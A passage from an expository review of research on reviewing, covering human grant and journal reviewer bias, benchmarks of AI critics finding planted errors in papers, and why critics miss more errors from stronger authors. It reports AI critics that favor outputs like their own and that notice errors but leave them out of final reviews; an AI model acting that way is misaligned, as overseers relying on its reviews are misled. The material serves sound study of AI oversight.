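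*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that reviewers' preferences outweigh their expertise at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of active scientists score the applications, and the NIH funds them almost strictly in order of score. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), describes the method in detail and covers almost 100,000 applications.

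Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Researchers whom many colleagues cite probably also write better applications, so simply comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would be misleading. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members.

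To distinguish expertise from favoritism, Li used a simple model. Let *Q* be the true quality of an application and *U* the value of the best other use of the money. The reviewer does not know *Q* but has some information about it, *s*. An impartial reviewer recommends the application if its expected quality is above *U*:

*E*(*Q* | *s*) > *U*

A close reviewer has better information, but also gains a private benefit *B* if the application succeeds, and so recommends it if

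*E*(*Q* | *s*) > *U* − *B*

Closeness makes the estimate more accurate but also lowers the bar. Better information helps strong applications and hurts weak ones, while a lower bar helps applications of any quality. If *B* is too large, the committee learns nothing from the recommendation and does best to ignore it.

The model requires a measure of quality for every application, including those the NIH rejected. Applicants for these grants have often almost finished the research they propose, and many publish it even if they are rejected. Li matched application titles to articles that the same researchers published soon afterwards, and counted how often other scientists cited those articles.

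The results showed both expertise and favoritism. Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation's improvement in quality. But committees with close reviewers were also better at identifying applications that would later be highly cited. On balance, the benefit of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from favoritism. Li estimated in the draft that treating applicants with close reviewers as if they had none would lower the quality of funded research by two to three percent. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published version, puts the loss at around 3%.

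That is a small margin, and it depends on citations being a fair measure of quality. Researchers may cite work they like as well as work that is good. If reviewers share their community's tastes, their seemingly better information about quality may partly be an ability to predict what their colleagues will cite.

### Harsher scores from specialists

In an experiment at an American medical school, closeness had the opposite effect. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with the organizers of a grant competition for research on endocrine diseases, such as diabetes. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

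A librarian labelled each proposal with the standard keywords for medical papers, and Boudreau and colleagues measured how much these overlapped with the keywords of each reviewer's publications. They estimate that reviewers with the most overlap scored a proposal about one point lower than those with the least (0.86 or 1.10, depending on the controls). The effect is large, given that scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 after adjusting for differences between proposals and between reviewers. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so differences in quality between proposals cannot explain it.

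Boudreau and colleagues looked for two possible signs that close reviewers were marking down their rivals, and found neither. Proposals that were both close and highly novel, which would have been the most threatening competition, did not fare especially badly, and scores did not drop suddenly for the very closest proposals. Senior and junior reviewers reacted to closeness in much the same way.

Their preferred explanation is that specialists notice more about a proposal, and that most of the extra things they notice are flaws. This makes sense, because authors point out the merits of their own ideas, and understanding a stated merit takes less knowledge than seeing that a method won't work. If this explanation is correct, reviewers closer to a proposal's topic do detect more flaws, and the more distant reviewers rated proposals too highly.

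The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody knows how good the proposals were. The specialists may have been too harsh. Boudreau and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that specialists are better at telling the best proposals apart, but their experiment included no planted errors and didn't check whether the reviewers' objections were correct.

Even accurate criticism can be unfair if only some applicants receive it. If specialists read every proposal, their harshness would largely cancel out in the ranking. But when one proposal goes to specialists and another to outsiders, the first is at a disadvantage. Boudreau and colleagues suggest correcting scores statistically for each reviewer's general severity and for how far the reviewer's expertise is from the proposal's topic.

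### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

A reviewer who knows a field well will score it lower for the weaknesses they see in its methods, but may also score it higher because they want it to receive more funding. The net effect probably depends on how much the reviewing process lets that interest in the field's success influence scores.

NIH reviewers had plenty of opportunity for favoritism. The grants averaged \$1.7 million, the reviewers knew who the applicants were, and committee members discussed the applications before voting, so a permanent member could argue for a favorite. The medical school's competition offered prizes of \$2,500 and a better chance at a later seed grant. Its reviewers worked alone on anonymous proposals, and many had never published on endocrine disease. Because they had so little to gain from favoritism, their knowledge of flaws would have had more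 effect on the scores.

The studies also measured closeness differently. Li's measure may pick out the reviewers most likely to be sympathetic, because a reviewer who has cited an applicant has usually found the applicant's work useful. Researchers who share keywords, by contrast, may think little of each other's work. The range of closeness differed too. NIH committees are specialized, so even a reviewer who had never cited the applicant was probably closer to the work than many of the medical school's outsiders.

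Boudreau and colleagues mention several of these differences in their own comparison with Li. Neither study varied the reviewers' interest in the outcome while holding their knowledge constant, which would be the direct test. Favoritism may also not be self-interested at all. People tend to choose a field because they think it important, and a reviewer can sincerely overrate work for the same reason. (AI models that favor outputs like their own show a similar bias, called self-preference.)

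### Novel ideas and positive results

Some biases affect close and distant reviewers alike. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but more lowered them, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight-line estimate, which misses this curve, put the most novel proposals 2.67 points below the least novel ones.

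This result is less secure than the one for closeness, because the experimenters could not assign novelty at random. They controlled for the topic, the author's publication record and features of the text, using 689 scores for proposals from within the university. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that very novel proposals may still be worse on average. They also tested whether the penalty for novelty depended on the reviewer's closeness to the subject, and found no sign that it did. An expert's knowledge comes from existing research, so it may be of limited help in judging an idea that departs from that research.

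Expertise also doesn't prevent reviewers from favoring positive results. The reviewers in the trial by Emerson and colleagues were orthopedics specialists, and the conclusion of the orthopedics paper they read still affected how many errors they found. Reviewers skilled in research methods might be less prone to this bias, because they have learned to judge a study's design separately from its result, but that is a conjecture.

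## Do AI critics find planted errors in research papers?

Researchers now test AI critics with planted errors, much as the BMJ tested its reviewers. The best models tested in 2026 found 60–80% of the planted errors, while the BMJ's reviewers found about 30%, though the papers and counting rules differ too much to compare these figures exactly. Weaker models found far fewer errors than the best ones, and better instructions can triple a model's score.

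### The first benchmarks

In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) tested GPT-4 on 13 short computer science papers, each containing one planted error. GPT-4 found seven of the errors.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used real errors instead of planted ones. Their benchmark, SPOT, contains 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields, all serious enough for a correction or retraction. They collected the errors from withdrawal notices for preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticize published papers. They kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged.

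Each model received the full paper, including images, and had to list every error and its location. The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1% and Llama 4 Maverick 0.9%. Results varied from run to run, and o3 found 37.8% of the errors at least once in four attempts at each paper.

If a test uses known errors, a critic with web access may be able to look up the corrections. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives this as a reason to insert new errors instead. A critic could still find the original paper and compare the two versions, as some of the BMJ's reviewers did.

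For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues had AI models insert the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 read a machine learning paper, listed its main claims, and rewrote passages so that one claim no longer held. The same model then discarded errors that seemed too easy to spot or that a fresh copy of the model could find. This left 713 altered papers with one error each.

Each critic could flag up to ten suspicious passages per paper. GPT 5 found 39.1% of the errors, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 found 35.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 19.8%. GPT 5 scored higher than Gemini partly because it typically flagged nine passages, while Gemini flagged four. When only the first three passages counted, GPT 5's score fell to 19.2% and Gemini's to 15.7%.

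### Results from 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the best single model on three benchmarks from 2026. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, and GPT-5.5 found up to 71.6% of the errors.

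The third benchmark is the most carefully designed. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 errors into 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all newer than the models' training data. Every paper had three altered versions with four errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant. They also kept an unaltered version of each paper to measure false alarms. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning.

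More capable models have come out since these tests, so today's best critics probably find more planted errors. But the difference between o3's 21% and GPT-5.5's 71% doesn't measure progress, because the scores come from different benchmarks and each benchmark's makers choose how hard it is. Litvak had to replace an initial set of errors because the models found them too easily.

### How much the critic's strength matters

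Nguyen and colleagues had six models each review the same 24 papers twice, once with a single prompt and once through a program called OpenAIReview. The program has the model check one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the paper.

| Critic | Errors found with a single prompt | Errors found with OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | 68% |
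| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31% | 56% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31% | 53% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 15% | 33% |

The two models that found the most planted errors are expensive frontier models and the other four are cheaper, so stronger critics found more. The program helped every model, and with it DeepSeek's cheap model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 with a single prompt.

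Among frontier models, general ability predicts error detection less well. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked only for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the planted errors in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. A 471-word prompt that listed four kinds of error to check for raised Gemini's detection rate for mathematical errors from 2% to 41%. Gemini could already find many of these errors but had not checked for them, much like the journal reviewers who did worse than novices with a checklist. A low detection rate therefore doesn't prove that a critic is too weak to find the errors.

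Newer models do not always score higher. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 errors, fewer than the older Opus 4.6 (59) and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 (60). Gaps this small could be due to chance. They could also reflect the number of comments, since Opus 4.8 made the fewest of the three and systems that commented more generally found more errors.

Model size can also be a poor guide to how many errors a critic finds. According to *ProReviewer* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained for reviewing found 27% of the errors in a set of 115 papers, while a review program running on a general 397-billion-parameter model found 21%. But training on reviews doesn't guarantee success. Zubeldia and colleagues tested another 8-billion-parameter model, trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine learning conferences, and it found less than 2% of the errors in their test.

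### Which errors strong models miss

Citation errors, where a paper misstates what another paper found, are among the hardest to find. With the most detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found only 18% of citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 73–80% of the other types. In machine learning, it found 58%. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the models' better knowledge of the machine learning literature, and partly to machine learning citation errors that a well-read critic could spot without opening the cited paper.

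Zubeldia and colleagues also built a review program, Skepthical, that downloads the cited papers and checks claims against them. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers. Claude Code, an AI agent, could have downloaded the same papers but never did, and found at most 27%. So a critic can partly make up for missing knowledge by looking things up, but may not do so unless the program requires it.

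Critics also struggle to notice omissions. Litvak's eleven models and commercial tools together found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and all the participants they excluded. Without that statement, a reader should ask whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked.

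A missing control group is also an omission, but there is little evidence on how well models notice one. SPOT has only two errors in experimental setup, and Zubeldia and colleagues did not test for missing controls.

In 2025, AI critics had serious trouble finding errors in images. Over four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of SPOT's errors in equations and proofs but none of its duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 was much worse at equations but found 44.4% of the duplicated figures. The three newer benchmarks alter text, numbers and equations but not images, so they do not show whether this weakness remains.

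Results for equations are mixed. GPT-5.5 found 74–91% of the mathematical errors planted by Zubeldia and colleagues, but even with OpenAIReview it found only 47% of the small changes that Nguyen and colleagues made to formulas and numbers. One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues ran the models without extended reasoning. Some of their changes also weren't clear errors. In a sample of 40 from all categories, they judged seven to be invalid or ambiguous, mostly altered numbers and empirical claims.

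False claims and flawed experiments were easier to find. In the same test, GPT-5.5 found 83% of the false claims and 85% of the experimental flaws, such as reversed cause and effect. But human reviewers mostly overlooked the unsupported conclusions of the invented migraine trial.

AI critics sometimes notice an error but leave it out of the review, as human reviewers may do. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main review round of AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The system examines a paper in five stages, each for a different kind of flaw, and then combines the findings. In a test with 783 planted flaws, it found 64%, while a single prompt found 43%. The stage for flaws in a paper's significance found 53% of them, but the final review mentioned only 45%. *ProReviewer* also lists errors that appear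 in the critic's notes but not in its review as a common cause of failure.

### Who made the errors

In most of these benchmarks, a model inserts the errors. FLAWS is the most informative on whether that model's strength matters, because it used two models of different strength to insert errors. GPT 5 was the best of the five critics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest overall score.

| Critic | Share found of errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Share found of errors by GPT 5 |
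|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% |

All five critics found fewer of GPT 5's errors. Stronger authors may make errors that are harder to find, but Xi and colleagues say the filtering could also explain the result. Each inserting model removed its own easy errors, and GPT 5 was much stricter. Only 7% of the errors it wrote survived the filters, compared with 39% of Gemini's.

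The results don't clearly show that critics are better at finding errors inserted by their own family of models. Gemini scored 42% lower on GPT 5's errors than on its own, but Claude, which inserted neither set, also scored 38% lower on GPT 5's. The filters could be hiding such an advantage, because they removed errors that a copy of the inserting model had found.

Zubeldia and colleagues did not filter errors this way. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the machine learning errors. When asked only for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found just 11% of the errors it had planted, while GPT-5.5 found 64% of them. Planting an error evidently takes less skill than noticing one, so even a weak model can produce a hard test.

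Errors written by models may still be unrepresentative. Nguyen and colleagues, who used Gemini 3 Flash to write theirs, warn that models may plant the kinds of error that other models easily notice. Detection rates would then overstate how often AI critics find the mistakes that human experts care about.

### False alarms

Estimates of false alarms depend heavily on how researchers count them. In SPOT, only 6.1% of the errors that o3 reported matched an error on the benchmark's list, and Son and colleagues count all the rest as false. They consider it very unlikely that models found real errors outside the list. But *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, cites a documented case of such an error and concludes that the share of matches does not measure how many criticisms are true.

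Zubeldia and colleagues instead used software and other models to assess every criticism of the unaltered papers. For most systems, less than 10% of the criticisms were clearly false. Criticisms of the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These figures are uncertain because the models' assessments of general criticisms often differed, and nobody checked them against a human's.

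Prompts that increase detection can also increase false alarms. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the errors with the 471-word prompt, and 17% of its criticisms of the unaltered papers were false. With a prompt of almost 6,000 words, it found 61% of the errors, and 3% of its criticisms were false. A benchmark that measures only detection would rank the shorter prompt higher.

### Checking trial reports against CONSORT

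Models can also differ in how strictly they apply the same standard. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) had three models check 20 published trials against 37 items from the CONSORT reporting guideline. A model could give a full point, half a point or nothing for each item.

ChatGPT-4o gave the trials an average of 80.8% of the possible points, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 64.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 54.7%. If a journal required 90%, five of the trials would pass with ChatGPT-4o as the critic, and none would pass with either of the other models. The models also agreed only modestly on individual items, with a weighted kappa between 0.31 and 0.49 for each pair (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

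The models agreed almost completely on simple items, such as whether a paper states its objectives. They disagreed most about whether a paper explains why the trial ended or stopped. Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring rules, which gave no points for an item that did not apply to a trial. A model that ignored this rule would give higher scores without being more lenient about actual omissions.

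No human expert scored the trials, so ChatGPT-4o may have missed omissions or Claude may have scored too strictly. Tsybulnik and colleagues also cite a study in which two trained people reached a kappa of only about 0.54 on items that required judgment. Some of the disagreement between models may therefore come from vague criteria.

### Models compared with human reviewers

The BMJ's reviewers named about three of nine major errors. Litvak's test has the most similar number of errors, ten per paper, and the systems' scores ranged from 30% to 71%. A simple request for a referee report is closest to the instructions a human reviewer gets. Given that request, GPT-5.5 found 60–64% of the errors in the two fields, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37–44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11–12%. On these figures, the typical human reviewer falls between the weakest and the strongest of the three models.

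But none of these benchmarks tested human reviewers on the same altered papers, and the papers and errors differ. The BMJ's figure covers only major errors in clinical trials, whereas Zubeldia and colleagues included typos and slightly altered decimals, which a human reviewer might see and ignore. Many of the model-written errors, though, had to pass filters that removed the easy ones.

The counting rules favor the models in at least one way, because a model, unlike a human reviewer, has no reason to stop once it has found enough to justify rejection. In its best run for Litvak, GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, and nobody checked how many were correct. Other models also decided whether a comment matched a planted error, while two researchers did this for the BMJ, but this difference probably matters less. A person who checked the verdicts for one of Zubeldia's papers agreed with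 96% of them, although in every disagreement the models had credited a detection that the person did not.

The time spent is also hard to compare. The BMJ's reviewers had three weeks, but may have worked on the paper for only a few hours. In Zubeldia's tests, a single model took one or two minutes per paper and cost about 50 cents.

Biswas and colleagues compared AI and human reviews of the same real papers using only people's survey opinions. In 5,834 responses, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher on a five-point scale for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors themselves. Among the conference reviewers and organizers, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught.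 Participation was voluntary, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

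## What does a critic miss as the author gets stronger?

When the critic stays the same and the author gets stronger, the critic rejects a smaller share of the author's wrong answers. It still accepts most of the right ones, so its approval becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the FLAWS benchmark, all five critics found fewer of the errors that the stronger model had planted, which suggests this pattern, but differences in filtering could also explain the result. Mistakes that models make on their own provide better evidence.

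### Fifteen models in both roles

Zhou and colleagues used each of 15 models as both author and critic. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The models answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 language reasoning questions, such as whether a conclusion follows from a short text. Every question had a known answer, which the critic didn't see. The critic read the question and one proposed answer, wrote out its reasoning, then gave a verdict.

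Weak authors fail on easy problems while strong authors mostly fail on hard ones, so comparing critics' results on all wrong answers would be misleading. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured detection only on problems that every author had got wrong at least once in its 64 attempts, and used the same number of wrong answers from each author. They chose right answers the same way.

Harder problems therefore can't explain why Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers in mathematics but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Nearly every critic showed a similar decline in all three subjects. The critics mostly accepted more than 70% of the weakest authors' right answers, and close to 100% of the strongest authors'. So they were more likely to approve a stronger author's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

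The decline also appeared with a 235-billion-parameter model and with two other sets of grading instructions, one of which told the critic to solve the problem first. Two critics that reason at length before giving a verdict also missed more of the stronger authors' errors, though their detection rates apparently didn't fall as low.

Qwen2.5-72B was equally skilled in both cases, but its detection rate differed by 51 percentage points. This rules out the simplest version of the judge account, in which the number of missed errors depends only on the critic's skill. But the result doesn't show that the gap between author and critic is the cause, because strong authors' errors may be harder for any critic to find.

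### Contradictions and consistent mistakes

Zhou and colleagues think that weak authors make obvious mistakes, while strong authors make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. In their example, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18.

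Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd. It then added the probabilities of all the cases, including that one, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, the critic, identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer.

GPT-4o made a subtler mistake on the same problem. It claimed that both numbers must be odd, overlooking the case where both people pick 2, and calculated 25/36 without any further error. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false claim in its review and accepted the answer. It had solved the problem when reviewing Llama's answer, so it could have found GPT-4o's mistake. It seems to have followed GPT-4o's argument instead of solving the problem itself.

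To see whether this pattern is general, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. It found fewer of these surface errors in stronger authors' answers. This fits the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini is a critic too, and may have missed more of the stronger authors' errors. A more direct test would leave out every answer with a surface error and check whether detection still falls as authors get stronger.

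Similarity between author and critic could also contribute. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images. They were more likely to accept their own, even after adjusting for how lenient each critic was and how easy each author's errors were to accept. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B are different models but come from the same developer, so the 17% figure may partly reflect shared blind spots. Shared blind spots can't fully explain the decline, because critics from other families showed it too.

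### How much a stronger critic helps

Averaged over all problems, a critic's balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with its own solve rate. But the pattern changed when Zhou and colleagues grouped the problems by difficulty, which they measured by the average solve rate of all the models. The table gives approximate figures for pairs of critics on mathematics problems:

| Problems (average solve rate) | Weaker critic | Stronger critic | Difference in balanced accuracy |
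|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (20–30%) | Solves 40% | Solves 60% | Almost none |
| Medium (40–50%) | Solves 50% | Solves 80% | 5 points |
| Very easy (90–100%) | Solves nearly all | Solves nearly all | 10 points |

On medium problems, the better a model was at solving problems, the better it was as a critic. On hard problems, balanced accuracy stopped rising after some initial gains in mathematics and hardly rose in the other two subjects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a critic needs a certain level of ability to judge hard problems reliably, and that none of their models had reached it. Even the best model solved no more than about 60% of these problems. Today's frontier models are much stronger, so they may be past the range where accuracy was flat.

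On easy problems, critics' balanced accuracy rose in step with their solve rate until the solve rate reached about 90%. Above that, small differences in solve rate went with large differences in balanced accuracy. This may be because solve rates can't exceed 100%, rather than because a new ability appears at 90%. Critics that solve nearly every problem have nearly the same solve rate, even if some of them are much better at spotting a subtle mistake.

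Difficulty affected false alarms more than detection. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on such errors, reports that the critic in this study rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. This is partly because critics compare answers with their own solutions, which are often wrong on hard problems. Detection showed no clear trend with difficulty, except that the two critics that reasoned at length found more errors on easier problems.

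Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as critics of weak, medium and strong authors, and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the author improved. Both critics rejected fewer than half of the strongest author's wrong answers in language reasoning, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was still slightly better overall because it accepted more of the right answers.

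### What the critic adds

Suppose a user has an author write 1,000 answers and keeps only those that the critic accepts. The share of right answers among those kept is

*g·a* / (*g·a* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *d*))

where, as before, *g* is the author's share of right answers, *a* the critic's acceptance rate for them, and *d* its detection rate. The table uses the two measured detection rates, 68% and 17%. The other inputs are assumptions: the weaker author is right 60% of the time, the stronger author is right 80% of the time, and the critic accepts 90% of either author's right answers.

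| | Weaker author | Stronger author |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers written | 600 | 800 |
| Right answers accepted | 540 | 720 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 128 | 166 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 81% | 81% |
| Improvement due to the critic | 21 points | 1 point |

The two authors' answers are equally reliable after the critic filters them. The critic rejects 272 wrong answers and 60 right ones from the weaker author. It rejects 34 wrong answers and 80 right ones from the stronger author, so most of the stronger author's rejected answers are right.

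Some of this decline would happen with any critic, because a stronger author makes fewer errors to remove. If the critic still detected 68% of the stronger author's errors, 92% of the accepted answers would be correct, an improvement of 12 points. So the lower detection rate accounts for a little over half of the drop in improvement from 21 points to 1. The stronger author is still more useful, since it supplies 720 correct answers that the critic accepts, instead of 540.

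Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect with real models. On 181 moderately difficult mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B answered correctly 10.3 percentage points less often than the larger Gemma2-27B. Among the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the difference was only 2.5 points. This reduction was larger than usual. Over all problems, filtering out the answers that the critic rejected usually closed 30–50% of the difference between a weaker and a stronger author.

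Pairing a cheap author with an expensive critic can be good value. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% with GPT-4o as its critic, about the same as GPT-4o's 95.2% as the author. GPT-4o wrote less than half as much text when it was the critic as when it was the author. The pairing doesn't help a developer whose author is already the strongest model available, which is when a critic adds least.

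### Judges trained on older authors

Developers often train a model specifically to judge, using answers from the author models available at the time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well such a judge assesses newer and stronger authors. The older authors solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the newer ones solved 42–50%.

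The judge saw two answers by the same author, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. Because judges often favor whichever answer comes first, Singh and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the judge was right both times. A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%.

They trained three models as judges, each with three training methods, on about 70,000 pairs. The table shows the judges' scores on new problems, using the training method that worked best for most of them:

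| Judge | Trained on older authors, tested on older | Trained on older authors, tested on newer | Trained on newer authors, tested on newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Across all models and methods, judges trained on older authors scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on newer authors than on older ones. Training on newer authors' answers instead raised scores on newer authors by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Judges trained on newer authors also did reasonably well on older ones, scoring from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher than judges trained on older authors.

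Much of the judges' decline on newer authors probably comes from those authors' answers being harder to judge, rather than from the judges' training being out of date. The same three models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on newer authors even before Singh and colleagues trained them. Harder problems may also have contributed. Singh and colleagues could only use problems on which an author had given both right and wrong answers, which probably excluded many easy problems for the stronger authors.

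These declines are far smaller than the 51-point drop in the Qwen2.5-72B example, perhaps because the task was different and the range of authors was narrower. A judge that marks almost every answer as right can still do well at choosing the better of two, as long as it rates the right answer slightly higher. A developer who uses a judge only to rank answers may therefore lose less as authors improve than one who relies on it to reject bad work.

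The judges' scores fell at least as much on new problems as they did with new authors. The Mistral-24B judge trained on newer authors scored 81.3% on new answers to problems it had seen in training and 71.1% on problems it had not seen.

### Errors that a near-equal also misses

An experiment on user feedback shows how a judge can look reliable with a weak author and fail with a strong one. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, mostly about software and mathematics, and had a model plant an error in each answer, in four different versions. One kind of error left out a crucial detail. For example, a command meant to delete only inactive user accounts would lose that condition and delete every account.

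Two authors, the small Qwen3-8B and the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash, then each revised every flawed answer twice, once with a message from a simulated user explaining how to fix the error and once without help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases in which only the revision with the message fixed the error. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger relative of Gemini 3 Flash, which revision was better, without showing it the message.

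| Author of the revisions | Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the fixed answer | The author itself chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 54.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better than Qwen3-8B at judging Qwen3-8B's revisions, but no better than Gemini 3 Flash at judging Gemini 3 Flash's revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to the smaller capability gap between the two Gemini models, since errors that were too hard for Gemini 3 Flash were also hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

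The case selection helps explain why. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without help, so the judge's cases came from the remaining 14%. Qwen3-8B fixed only about half, which left many easy errors for the judge to catch. The same may happen whenever a capable author checks its own work. The remaining errors are those it couldn't detect, and a critic of similar ability will often miss them too.

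Don-Yehiya and colleagues also kept the author and judge the same throughout a test, with Gemini 3 Flash judging only Qwen3-8B's revisions. Gemini 3 Flash chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for errors it had been able to fix on its own as an author, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only with help. It was worse at judging the errors it had missed as an author, but still chose the fixed answer most of the time.

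The judge could usually detect these errors in isolation, however. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the judge compare each original answer with a version that differed only in the planted error, it preferred the original 97–99% of the time. Two revisions differ in many other ways, such as tone and formatting, and the judge often preferred a more polished answer that was still wrong. So the smaller gap may have made the judge less likely to detect an error among other differences.

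The judge did worse on revisions of answers from real conversations. It chose the revision that addressed the user's complaint 54% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are less reliable because a model labeled which revisions addressed the complaint. Its labels agreed well with a human's on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24).

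*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper, models the chance that a critic accepts an error as depending on the error as well as the critic. A critic that does very well on average may still accept certain errors almost every time, and a stronger author makes more of these. The paper therefore recommends measuring a critic on the author's own errors rather than on artificial errors or those of other models. By this standard, a high score on a planted-error benchmark is weak evidence that a critic can check the newest model well. Gupta and Joshi add that tests on a fixed set of answers may understate the problem in training, where the author keeps changing.

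### When author and critic improve together

Researchers have observed since at least 2022 that stronger models are harder to criticize. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained five OpenAI models of different strengths to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in summaries. Each model learned both tasks together, so the author and the critic had the same knowledge.

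Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to critique, but they were also better at critiquing their own summaries. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, OpenAI's overview of the research, makes the stronger claim that greater scale improved the critiques more than the summaries. The trend was similar but less consistent on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers.

Criticism improved as the author and critic both got stronger, even though the gap between them stayed at about zero, which is evidence against the gap account. Together with the results of Zhou and colleagues, this suggests that a stronger author makes errors that are harder to find, and a stronger critic finds more of them.

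How reassuring this is depends on which effect is larger. We can't tell that for current models and harder tasks from a result about summaries written by models from 2022. A summary can also be hard to critique because it has few flaws, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured detection only on answers known to be wrong.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well each model could critique an answer with how well it could tell whether the answer was flawed. They found no clear sign that critiquing ability was catching up as models grew. Even the larger models could probably detect some flaws that their critiques left out.

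## Can a critic judge work it could not have produced?

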